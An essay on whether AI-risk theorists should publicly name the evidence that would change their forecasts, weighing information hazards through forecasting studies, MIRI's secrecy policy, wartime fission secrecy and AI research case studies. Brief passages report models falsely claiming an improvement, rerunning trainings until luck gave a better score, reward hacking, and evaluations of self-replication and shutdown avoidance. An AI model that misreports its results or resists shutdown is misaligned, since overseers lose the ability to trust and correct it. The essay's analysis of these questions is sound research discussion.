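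Skeptics had doubts too, mostly about the people running the test. Eve saw "powerful incentives for safety organizations" to conclude that a model had technically met the criteria. Blake pointed out that evaluators could pressure a model into behaving badly under artificial conditions, and would have given a much lower probability if the question had been about models doing these things unprompted in the real world. James thought a model might have all three abilities in a very weak form, which the wording allows. Avoiding shutdown could mean starting a new copy whenever someone deletes the old one, or it could mean the far harder task of breaking into secure data centers and running there undetected.

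All of these participants had some reason to think the result might not reflect the danger, so they adjusted their probabilities or complained about the wording, but they still gave a forecast.

### How well people know their own cruxes

Some of the answers may not be reliable. One question was about two AI-caused disasters within three years, the second much worse than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37%. When the organizers asked again and allowed about an hour, the median answer was 17%, slightly lower than the group's starting forecast. The group had not reached a consensus, with one person answering 90% and another 6%.

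Participants also changed their minds in ways they had not predicted. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts. But six of them lowered their forecasts during the project, and three gave the growing response from governments and the public as their reason. At the time, GPT-4 had just come out and regulators were starting to pay attention.

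This makes it more plausible that some theorists decline to name a crux because they don't know what it is. It also reduces the benefit of an answer, which matters when a theorist weighs that benefit against a possible information hazard. Someone who names a crux in ten minutes may change their mind after thinking for an hour, and is even more likely to have changed it by the time the evidence arrives.

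The rankings are also uncertain because of the sample. The organizers repeatedly drew new groups of 11 at random from the answers they had, to test how much the ranking of questions changed. The concerned group's top few questions mostly stayed near the top. The skeptics' ranking was largely noise, apart from a few questions at the top.

### Did anyone withhold a crux?

Rosenberg and colleagues do not report anyone refusing to name a crux over concerns about information hazards or test-gaming. They also do not report asking participants whether they were withholding anything.

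The nearest case is again Ume, who believed that people could reach superintelligence by cleverly combining existing methods, given enough computing power. Ume was "not comfortable with speculating in much more detail in a relatively public setting" and gave no reason there, but the obvious one is worry about helping developers. Like Yudkowsky and Ruthenis, Ume withheld a mechanism but was willing to say what evidence would matter. Ume's forecast would move by 57 points on the evaluator question, more than anyone else's.

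The study required participants to describe an event and give probabilities, which they could do without explaining how anyone would bring the event about.

A quiet refusal would be hard to spot, though. Only five to eight of the 11 concerned participants answered each ten-minute question, compared with seven to 11 of the skeptics. The organizers dropped a few inconsistent answers, but most of the gaps are blanks that the report doesn't explain. The most likely cause is lack of time, since the skeptics worked longer hours and were better at meeting deadlines. All 22 participants answered the evaluator question, one of those that asked for an hour's work. A participant who had thought of a dangerous crux could also have left it out of the 250 suggestions without anyone knowing.

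The choice of participants matters more than the blanks. The organizers looked for people who would collaborate and explain their views clearly, and paid them to discuss cruxes. Anyone who objected to naming cruxes therefore had good reason not to join. The concerned group also held milder views than the theorists whose refusals critics complain about. The highest starting forecast in the group was 65%, while Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The study mentions Soares only as someone whose change of mind would count as evidence.

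The study is therefore good evidence that people who are seriously worried about AI can name near-term cruxes without describing how to build anything, but very weak evidence about how often theorists withhold them. To measure how often they do, researchers would need to ask the leading theorists directly, let them answer "I would rather not say", and ask those who do for their reason.

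## Does naming a crux reveal a dangerous path?

The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study mostly named observations as cruxes. Anyone can say "I would expect general AI soon if a model wrote a great novel unaided" without knowing what the model would need to do that. "General AI will come from giving models this kind of memory" names a mechanism, which reveals a path to more capable AI if the theory behind it is right. Naming an observation may also reveal a path, depending on how much a competent reader can work out from it.

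### When an observation gives away its mechanism

Suppose a reader can think of 20 ingredients that current AI might lack, and thinks each is equally likely to be the one a theorist has in mind. If the theorist names writing a novel as the crux, and the reader thinks 15 of the 20 would help a model do that, the reader's chance of picking the right ingredient rises from 5% to about 7%. If the theorist instead names an odd puzzle that only two of the ingredients would help solve, the chance rises to 50%. These numbers are invented, but in general, readers can more easily infer the mechanism behind an observation when few mechanisms could produce it.

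The conditions a theorist attaches to an observation can reveal more than the observation itself. Someone who says "I would be alarmed if a model with no separate memory store learned a new trade in a week" reveals that they think memory stores matter. Theorists usually add such conditions to stop a model from passing in an uninteresting way, so guarding against test-gaming can make an information hazard worse. Ruthenis, for example, wanted to see an AI gain much more from longer thinking than from running many copies in parallel. A reader could infer that he thinks long chains of reasoning are important. This probably did no harm, because OpenAI was already training models to think for longer, but another condition might point to something that nobody was working on.

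The other answers on record reveal even less. Developers wanted models that could work for 8 hours long before a commenter named that threshold, and evaluators were already testing whether models could replicate themselves. Benson-Tilsen came closest to naming an ingredient when he asked for models that form new concepts as well as scientists do, but he didn't say how to build one. A theorist who is nervous about naming a particular observation can often name a broader one instead. "A model makes a discovery that wins a major scientific prize" fits almost any theory of what models lack, although the theorist may have to wait longer to see it.

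### Theories that are neither known to be true nor known to be false

A theorist doesn't know whether their theory of AGI is true, so Yudkowsky's dilemma, that a true theory is harmful to state and a false one is useless, doesn't by itself rule out naming mechanisms. If the theory has a 10% chance of being right, the expected harm from stating it is a tenth of what it would be if the theory were certain, and the theory gives much weaker support to any forecast that depends on it. The expected harm and value of stating a theory both rise with the chance that it is true, so that chance alone can't settle whether to state it. A theorist who treats the theory as nearly certain to justify staying silent also can't call it a guess when a forecast based on it fails.

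The dilemma is about stating a theory, but a critic usually wants to know what would count against it. Theorists who think current methods lack an essential ingredient are wrong if those methods succeed without it. They could say, "I am wrong if the next models, built in the same way as the last, can run a small company for a year." That reveals only that they think current methods are not enough, which most of them have already said in public.

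A theorist could also explain the mechanism to one competent critic instead of telling everyone, and the critic would then report whether it supported the forecast. The critic might leak the mechanism, and other critics might not trust the report. But the critic could still tell the theorist that the idea was already in the literature, or that somebody had tried it and it had failed.

### Not knowing which details matter

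The best argument for withholding a crux is that a theorist can't tell in advance which details are dangerous. Developers know things about their own systems that the theorist doesn't, so a remark that seems harmless to the theorist could complete a developer's half-formed idea.

MIRI built its research policy partly on this worry. In a 2018 post, Nate Soares announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organization unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Two of the five reasons Soares gives concern hazards. MIRI's insights might help developers build more capable AI, and researchers thought more freely when they could consider that risk at publication instead of before they spoke to a colleague. The other three reasons were that MIRI was in a hurry, its half-formed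 thoughts would be of little use to outsiders, and its researchers would work faster if they did not have to explain and defend their intuitions. A MIRI employee who recalled the policy in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* mentioned only the fear of speeding up AI.

Soares did not know whether MIRI's insights would be dangerous, and he uses two pieces of mathematics to explain why. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so if a length is between 2 and 3, its square is between 4 and 9. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, and its discoverer could publish it without any risk of speeding up AI. Probability theory is more worrying because it was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though it can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself and a programmer can build a system that does so while hardly thinking about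 probability. Soares thought MIRI should spread its work as widely as possible if it turned out to be like interval arithmetic, but he was much less sure if it was like probability theory. He thought it very hard to predict which other ideas an insight would lead to, so he favoured delay, possibly for a very long time.

This is a reasonable defence of keeping quiet about a deep new theory of how minds work, but a weaker defence of refusing to name an observation, whose practical consequences are much easier to list. It would also justify withholding nearly every basic result in mathematics or computer science. The benefits of publishing are as hard to foresee as the harms. One case from MIRI is mildly reassuring. Its staff worried about whether logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, was safe to release, and then released it. By 2018, according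 to Soares, machine learning researchers were not using it.

Soares also points out that the worry matters less if AGI is near, because a theoretical insight has little time to influence how developers build it. He did not want to rely on this in 2018, when MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines. Anyone who now expects AGI within a few years has less reason than he did to fear a theory's slow, unpredictable effects, but they still have reason to fear a technique that developers could use soon.

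#### The policy's costs, and MIRI's work now

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get useful criticism from outsiders, and show donors that its work was worth supporting. In December 2020, he wrote that the research program MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed. The employee who commented on the fundraiser said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". Much of what MIRI withheld probably would not have led to any advance, though a failed safety project could still contain something useful to developers, and outsiders can't check.

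According to MIRI (2025), it focused mainly on technical research until about 2022 and has since concentrated on raising the alarm. It now has a communications team, a governance team, and a small amount of technical research. Yudkowsky and Soares took their case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a MIRI channel that covers AI news every day. Several of MIRI's latest posts are memos for policymakers. In 2018, Soares had stressed that MIRI was not trying to persuade anyone, so leaving critics unanswered did it little harm. Now that most of its work is persuasion, refusing to say what evidence would matter hurts it more.

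MIRI has also turned the hazard argument into a proposed law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the largest training runs and prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence, including some work on algorithms. The coalition would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. If the ban worked, revealing a path would do less harm, because developers could not legally follow it. But governments would have to describe the forbidden research clearly enough for researchers to obey, which would mean naming some of the paths they feared.

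### Are the secrets new?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who used to work at Conjecture, came to believe in secrecy when he joined the alignment community but later turned against most secrecy. People often told him they had an extremely dangerous idea, and when he eventually heard it, it was often one that other researchers had published years earlier, with mixed results. He thinks this happens because someone who considers an idea too dangerous to pursue has little reason to search the literature for it. Searching might not help much, since researchers seldom publish failures. An apparent gap in the literature may be an idea that several doctoral students tried and gave up on.

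Millidge would call an idea hazardous only if there was strong empirical evidence for all of the following:

- It advances AI capabilities by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
- It works on real machine learning systems at scale.
- The machine learning community doesn't already know about it.
- It has no implications for safety and would only make AI more capable.

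Millidge accepts that such ideas exist, and says that someone who finds a way to speed up training a hundredfold should generally keep it quiet. But a theorist who refuses to name a crux would rarely meet his conditions, because theorists seldom test their ideas on large systems. Millidge sees this lack of testing as part of the problem, because an idea that nobody tests or criticizes remains impressive to its owner, who may also enjoy the status of having it.

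Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain, disagreed with several of the conditions. He asks the reader to imagine a world that has modern aircraft but no rockets. The first attempts at a rocket would be far worse than any aeroplane, and for a long time they wouldn't fly at all for lack of rocket fuel, but inventing that fuel would still be real progress. Byrnes expects AGI to need a change of this kind. He thinks the most hazardous AI research in the world is the work of obscure theoretical neuroscientists whose models do nothing very impressive, and all of that work would count as safe under Millidge's rule about results at scale.

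Byrnes also thinks the danger depends on who is speaking. If AGI requires a new approach, someone has probably proposed it already and been ignored. Another unknown person who proposes it will be ignored too, even if they are right. The same proposal is more dangerous in a NeurIPS keynote, from someone who controls research funding, or alongside code anyone can run. This weakens the case for many refusals to name a crux, because most theorists have little influence over what developers build. Yudkowsky is a harder case because he has a large audience, though the developers in it have mostly heard his warnings and carried on.

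Byrnes acknowledged that he and Millidge were drawing on different experiences. Millidge had worked close to mainstream machine learning, where thousands of researchers try every obvious improvement, so a secret there is probably an old idea. His sample is also biased, since he could only count secrets that people eventually told him. Byrnes was thinking about ideas that mainstream researchers ignore, which are less likely to be under development already but also less likely to be right.

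Some evidence suggests that small tests can mislead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach an easy level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Someone who tested both designs only on small models would have underestimated the transformer. This supports Byrnes against a strict demand for results at scale, but it also means that such an idea is worth most to developers with a lot of computing power.

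### Publish more, or publish nothing?

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano argues for publishing test tasks, results, and descriptions of what models do well and badly. He wrote it when the evaluation team now called METR was deciding how much to release. He would even publish small improvements in how to build agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) if they were hard to separate from the results. An observation that a theorist might name as a crux is very similar to a test task, so most of his argument applies to it.

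Christiano thinks underestimating AI is one of the easiest ways for safety precautions to fail. For example, a developer might wrongly believe that a model can't tell a test from real use. Better information about what models can do would help governments too, and it would mostly be new to outsiders, since people who work with the models every day already know their abilities well. He sees two downsides: impressive results attract investment, and a clear account of what models can't do helps researchers improve them. His "wild guess" is that the benefits are 5 to 10 times larger than the downsides.

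Christiano considers the harm so small partly because he thinks faster progress now slows progress later. If developers neglect agents today, they will find many easy improvements once they start investing in them. Improving agents enough to speed up AI by a day now uses up some of those improvements, which might slow progress by half a day later. Christiano thinks a later day is worth about twice as much for safety, because researchers will have more powerful systems to study and governments will be paying more attention, so the gain and the loss cancel out. But he accepts that the later slowdown could be anywhere from nothing to 0.9 days. If there is no slowdown, the whole day is lost, while a slowdown of 0.9 days would leave the world with a net gain equivalent to 0.8 days.

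Parts of the argument are now out of date. Christiano thought that agents might become as useful as people before models showed any serious reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes in a task instead of doing what its author intended. Scher and colleagues note that current models do this despite their developers' best efforts. Developers also no longer neglect agents, so fewer easy improvements remain. His point about underestimation doesn't depend on either assumption, and it matters most for a critic who wants to know what to watch for. He did not recommend publishing mechanisms to speed AI up, and he strongly discouraged anyone from trying to make the world safer that way.

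A post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues for close to the opposite policy. It treats almost every idea about AI as potentially dangerous, including research on what happens inside a model. Its reason is that many more people are trying to build superintelligence than to make it safe, and they have more money, so they are likely to get more out of anything that safety researchers publish. On this view, researchers should keep an idea to themselves unless it helps safety more than it helps capabilities. Even if an idea is already mostly public, the post argues, nobody should spread it even slightly further. Labeling an idea as frightening doesn't help either, because it also tells people that the idea is powerful.

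This is a fair point about mechanisms, but the policy leaves out the size of each effect. An idea that brings AGI forward by a minute counts as harmful even if publishing it would have exposed a serious mistake in someone's safety research. The post also makes an exception for writing that helps developers see the danger in their work. A well-chosen crux might do that, so even someone who wants to stop publishing research could have a reason to answer the critic.

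### An estimate of the harm

A rough way to estimate the harm is to multiply four numbers:

expected acceleration = chance that the idea is right × chance that developers don't already know it × chance that someone acts on it because of the speaker × months gained if they do

Each chance assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The table gives two sets of inputs, which are illustrations and not measurements.

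| Input | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The idea is right | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Developers don't already know it | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Someone acts on it because of the speaker | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Months gained | 24 | 24 |
| Expected acceleration | about 1 day | 1.8 months |

The high estimate is 50 times the low one, although no single input differs by more than a factor of six. Losing one day of preparation would probably make little difference to the chance of a catastrophe, but losing nearly two months could matter a great deal if governments were drafting controls at the time. Two people could therefore agree about how to do the calculation and still disagree about whether to answer the critic.

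Millidge and Byrnes could dispute every input. The chance that the idea is right is the hardest for an outsider to judge, because only the theorist has seen the idea. Millidge would put it low, since most clever ideas in machine learning fail. He would also expect developers to know the idea already. Byrnes would think it more likely that they don't, because mainstream researchers ignore some published ideas. The chance that someone acts because of the speaker could be close to zero for a stranger on a forum and much higher for a famous researcher.

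Both columns use a high figure, 24 months, for the time gained. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the transformer let developers reach a given performance with about a seventh of the computing power, with a 95% confidence interval from about a third to a forty-sixth. That saving equals nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate, so using 24 months assumes that the theorist's idea is as important as the transformer. Most of the individual changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved less than a factor of two. At the 2024 paper's rate of progress, a factor of two equals about 7.5 months. Using 7.5 months instead of 24 lowers the high estimate to 17 days and the low one to about 8 hours.

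Large gains are rare. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the improvement they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Anyone who thinks their secret is worth two years is claiming that it is comparable to those changes.

Independent discovery can also shrink the gain. Christiano points out that several people independently discovered chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, within two months of GPT-3's release. Announcing it on release day could have saved two months at most. If the months gained were 2 instead of 24, the high estimate would be less than five days.

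The gain also depends on who hears the idea. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that private techniques matter less for the most advanced models than for smaller and cheaper ones, because computing power matters more at the frontier. A leaked technique might therefore help a small developer catch up without bringing the most dangerous systems much closer. But all these measurements come from improvements to language models, so a theorist who expects AGI to come from a completely different design can reasonably argue that none of them apply and that even 24 months could be too low.

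### The unilateralist's curse

If several people have the same dangerous idea, it becomes public as soon as one of them publishes it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this leads to too much disclosure even when everyone means well. In their model, each person estimates the value of an act, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the act's true value is −1, meaning it is harmful, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone would go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people deciding independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50%. The most optimistic person decides for the whole group, so each person should be more cautious than they would be alone, or should go along with what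 most of the others would do.

The unilateralist's curse gives a theorist a reason to hesitate before revealing a mechanism that colleagues also know about and have kept quiet. It doesn't apply when nobody else has had the idea. Bostrom and colleagues treat an individual veto over publication as the same problem in reverse. If a group of theorists wanted to publish a joint list of the evidence that would change their minds, and any member could veto it, the most fearful member would decide for everyone.

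They also concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, since many people now admire dissidents and whistleblowers who acted alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes that concession central to its reply. Christiano agrees that small groups shouldn't act against the consensus about a risk, but he believed in 2023 that most AI safety researchers favoured sharing information about capabilities. Asking colleagues is the obvious way to learn the consensus, though it is awkward when the theorist would have to reveal a mechanism to ask. The theorist can usually ask a few of them about an observation without explaining the theory behind it.

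## What happened when technical paths were named or kept secret

Physicists faced the unilateralist's curse in 1939. Several groups had to decide whether to publish results that might lead to a bomb, and one group's decision settled the matter for the rest. Historians can reconstruct this case unusually well because they have the physicists' letters and telegrams, as well as captured German reports.

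### Fission, 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had suspected since 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, in which each nucleus that breaks up releases particles that break up others. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, as the historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable. Szilard was right about the general idea, but the versions he had in mind at the time would not have worked.

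In December 1938, scientists in Germany discovered that neutrons can split uranium. Nobody yet knew whether a splitting nucleus releases enough new neutrons to keep the process going. When Szilard asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep work on this question secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

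In February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing, and promised to cable if they agreed to do so. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had just found the same thing. Szilard and his friends then organized a scheme in which laboratories would send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

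Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy on principle, feared that others would publish first, and needed the credit to raise money for work on nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone would obey a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. A press release had also wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of American work, which made it look as though the secret was already out.

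On 22 April, the French team published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true number is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Within weeks, German physicists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and George Thomson decided to warn the British government. The news may also have helped start Soviet research.

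The first two premises of the hazard argument clearly held, since the paper pointed to a path and people acted on it. The third, that nobody would soon have found the path anyway, is more doubtful. Only Paris and Columbia were doing this experiment at the time, but Columbia had its own estimate of about two neutrons by mid-March, and physicists in several countries already understood why the number mattered. If Joliot had agreed to the scheme, it might have delayed the German and British programmes by some months, but every laboratory that could repeat the measurement would have had to keep silent too.

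Even the German response was slow. According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, the education ministry's project had little standing and lost many of its physicists to the draft. The army's weapons office took over on 1 September 1939, after receiving several letters from scientists, and got the physicists released.

Szilard's effort did not stop publication, and Weart says it "failed disastrously". But Germany never built a bomb, and the French paper also prompted British research that later contributed to the American bomb. A disclosure that reaches an enemy usually reaches allies too, so its effect on a race depends on which side makes better use of it.

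### Graphite and plutonium, 1940

The secrets physicists did keep were more specific. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was the obvious cheap candidate. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant a graphite reactor could work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, eventually asked him to.

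German physicists measured the same quantity later that year and got it wrong. They concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen. They never had enough heavy water. Soviet, French and British scientists also thought carbon was a poor choice. Weart writes that publishing the American value might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

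The secret's effect on the German programme is disputed. Wilhelm Hanle, a German physicist, worked out in 1941 that impurities such as boron could explain the high absorption. The historian Mark Walker has argued that the army chose heavy water partly because making graphite pure enough looked too expensive, so the choice wasn't simply a blunder. In 1942 the army decided that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war. An American paper would have corrected one measurement, but Germany would still have needed the graphite, the uranium and a government willing to pay for a very large project. The secret probably kept the Germans from finding a cheaper route to a reactor, but the case that it prevented a German bomb is much weaker.

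Graphite is still the strongest case for the hazard argument, because rivals were looking for its neutron absorption value and got it wrong. A theorist's crux will rarely contain a result that rivals are looking for. German physicists in 1940 would have learned nothing new from the statement "I would expect a bomb if someone built a working reactor", but they used the absorption value to decide which reactor to build.

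Physicists kept a related secret less well. In May 1940, Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that neutrons would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realizing it. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But on 15 June, the *Physical Review* published a paper by the Berkeley physicists Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of the process but had not seen its connection to fission. In July, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the German army that a reactor could produce a new explosive element, so Turner's delay kept the general idea from Germany for about two months at most.

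The Berkeley paper drew protests from as far away as Britain and helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, to organize censorship. Journal editors agreed to send papers on fission to his committee, which passed some as harmless and held back the rest. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers with their original dates, so their authors would not lose credit. Within weeks, without government involvement, his committee controlled what American physicists published about fission. The plan was much like Szilard's, but by then German troops had defeated France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

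### What the silence gave away

In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through foreign journals for new work on fission and found none. According to a short biography from the Linda Hall Library, he concluded that other countries must be working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Breit's committee had let some papers through, but evidently too few to make the field look normal.

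Flerov also had a personal reason to notice the Americans' silence, because they hadn't responded to his and Konstantin Petrzhak's 1940 discovery that uranium sometimes splits by itself. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin as recalling that this helped convince the Soviets that an American bomb was on the way.

It is less clear that Flerov's letter changed much. In it he complained that the official responsible for science had ignored his earlier letters. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies* gives more weight to Soviet spies, who reported the British and American projects soon after Germany invaded in June 1941 and made the Kremlin take its own physicists more seriously. The Soviet Union would therefore probably have started a bomb programme even if American journals had been full of harmless papers. Flerov could infer from the journals'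 silence that a project existed, but not that graphite worked.

After the war, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania tried to figure out, without any secret information, how the atomic bomb worked. They had worked on radar during the war and had no obligation to keep quiet. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, they sympathized with the argument that secrecy would gain little time and would slow American science. But by then Hiroshima had shown everyone that a bomb was possible, so their project is weak evidence of how long the secret would have lasted in 1940.

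### Has safety research sped up AI?

AI safety researchers have also published methods that developers went on to use. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict which outputs people prefer. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly as a step towards AI that does what people want. They used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

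The method turned out to be commercially useful. In early 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, came out that November and set off a rush of investment. Critics argue that safety researchers turned an awkward text predictor into a product and brought more dangerous systems closer.

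Christiano answered this charge in a January 2023 essay. He argued that RLHF had not mattered much commercially by then, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that other people would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought, as he later did about agents, that neglecting it would have left developers an easy improvement to make later.

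The evidence partly supports each side. In OpenAI's 2022 comparison, people preferred models trained only on good examples to plain GPT-3, but they liked models trained with RLHF best. Computer scientists had been training software agents on human ratings since at least 2008, so the method's main ingredients were already public. Somebody would probably have applied the idea to language models within a few years, so the 2017 paper may have saved developers some time, but not much. ChatGPT's release also showed how many people wanted to talk to a language model, which no paper on RLHF had shown. The release was a product decision that OpenAI might have made even with a slightly worse model.

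The case against interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, rests on less evidence. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues tried to design a layer that needed less computation than attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier text. They tested their designs on small artificial tasks, including one based on induction heads. Existing alternatives to attention did badly on these tasks, so they built a new layer called H3 to do better. A model built from H3 layers performed nearly as well as a transformer of similar size. Capabilities researchers therefore did use a finding about how models work, which fits the Effective Altruism Forum post's case for keeping nearly all such research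 private.

But the H3 researchers also used associative recall, a very similar task in which a model must retrieve the item paired with a cue. Researchers had been testing networks on it since at least 2014, so they could probably have found the same weakness without the work on induction heads. Developers have since released models that combine attention with layers of roughly this family, but it is hard to trace any of that progress to the Anthropic paper. Gundlach and colleagues also attribute most of the measured gains in efficiency to two older changes, so a large effect is unlikely. The finding may have helped designers diagnose the weakness better, but that is worth much less than two years of progress.

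### When someone names a missing ability

A public claim about what AI lacks is closer to a crux than a new training method is. François Chollet published the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test whether a program could infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples of colored grids. He argued that language models were poor at this, and in 2024 he helped launch a prize of more than $1 million for solving the puzzles. That December, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on unpublished puzzles, using a great deal of computing power. GPT-4o, released earlier that year, had scored about 5%.

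OpenAI knew about the test and included most of its public training puzzles in o3's training data. But naming the missing ability does not seem to have shown OpenAI how to supply it. The company had already released o1, which also learned by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and o3 also improved sharply on mathematics and programming. OpenAI would probably have built much the same model without Chollet's puzzles.

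Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience on the job, is a more recent example. In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a widely read essay that models' lack of this ability was a major reason to expect AGI later than many people in the field did. Models have since improved at something related. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to get substantially better at a board game over ten playthroughs. This may not be what Patel had in mind, because a model can get better over ten games without lasting changes to its parameters.

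Patel's essay may have drawn attention to continual learning, but it can't have revealed the problem, because psychologists showed in 1989 that neural networks tend to forget old tasks when they learn new ones. Many researchers had worked on the problem since then, and customers who had to explain the same thing to a chatbot repeatedly could also have complained to the developer. Patel's claim is a good example of a crux that someone could state publicly with little risk, because developers already faced the problem and had a strong commercial reason to solve it.

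### How much does knowing the answer help?

None of these cases has a control group. The research group Epoch AI came closer to an experiment when it tested whether AI agents could match a training method that human researchers had recently invented (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), lets a model teach itself from its own mistakes. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, to invent a new method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch then gave the task to two newer models that seemed to have memorized the paper, and finally gave Fable 5 the paper's text.

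| Model | What it knew of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | Nothing | No real improvement, though it claimed one |
| GPT-6 Astra | Seemed to have memorized it | Highest score, by partly rebuilding SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Seemed to have memorized it | Tried SDPO, then abandoned it |
| Claude Fable 5 | Had the full paper | Still below SDPO |

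The newer models did better, but this doesn't show how much disclosure helped, because they were also stronger. Astra might have beaten Sol on this task even if neither had seen the paper, because it may write better code and plan better experiments. Owen and Bye have a specific reason to credit memory for most of Astra's score, since Astra searched the starting code for "SDPO" and based its method on a partial copy. Fable 5.1 had also learned the method but abandoned it after several failed experiments.

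Comparing Fable 5's results with and without the paper is more informative, because the paper is the main difference between them. Chance could still explain part of any gap. Both original models had rerun nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, so luck clearly mattered in this task. Even with the whole paper, Fable 5 didn't match the human result, so carrying out the idea was a large part of the difficulty for that model.

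A full paper also contains much more than a theorist would reveal by naming a crux. Researchers could use Epoch's setup to test the difference by giving the same model nothing, a one-sentence hint such as "let the model learn from its own mistakes", or the full paper, and repeating each condition many times. If the model did no better with the hint than with nothing, that would support people who say that an idea alone is of little use.

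*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* provides some evidence about what happens when a question is named without its answer. In each of its two case studies, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to work on the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers rejected both results. Knowing the question was not enough for these agents. A human team at a leading laboratory would probably get further, and these agents will soon be out of date, so both studies are weak guides to what a developer could do with a hint next year.

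### Announcing a conclusion and withholding the details

In 2026, developers themselves began to announce alarming conclusions while withholding the evidence. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's November report on AI-accelerated research, saying it might help other developers, but left the main conclusion intact. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. It also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

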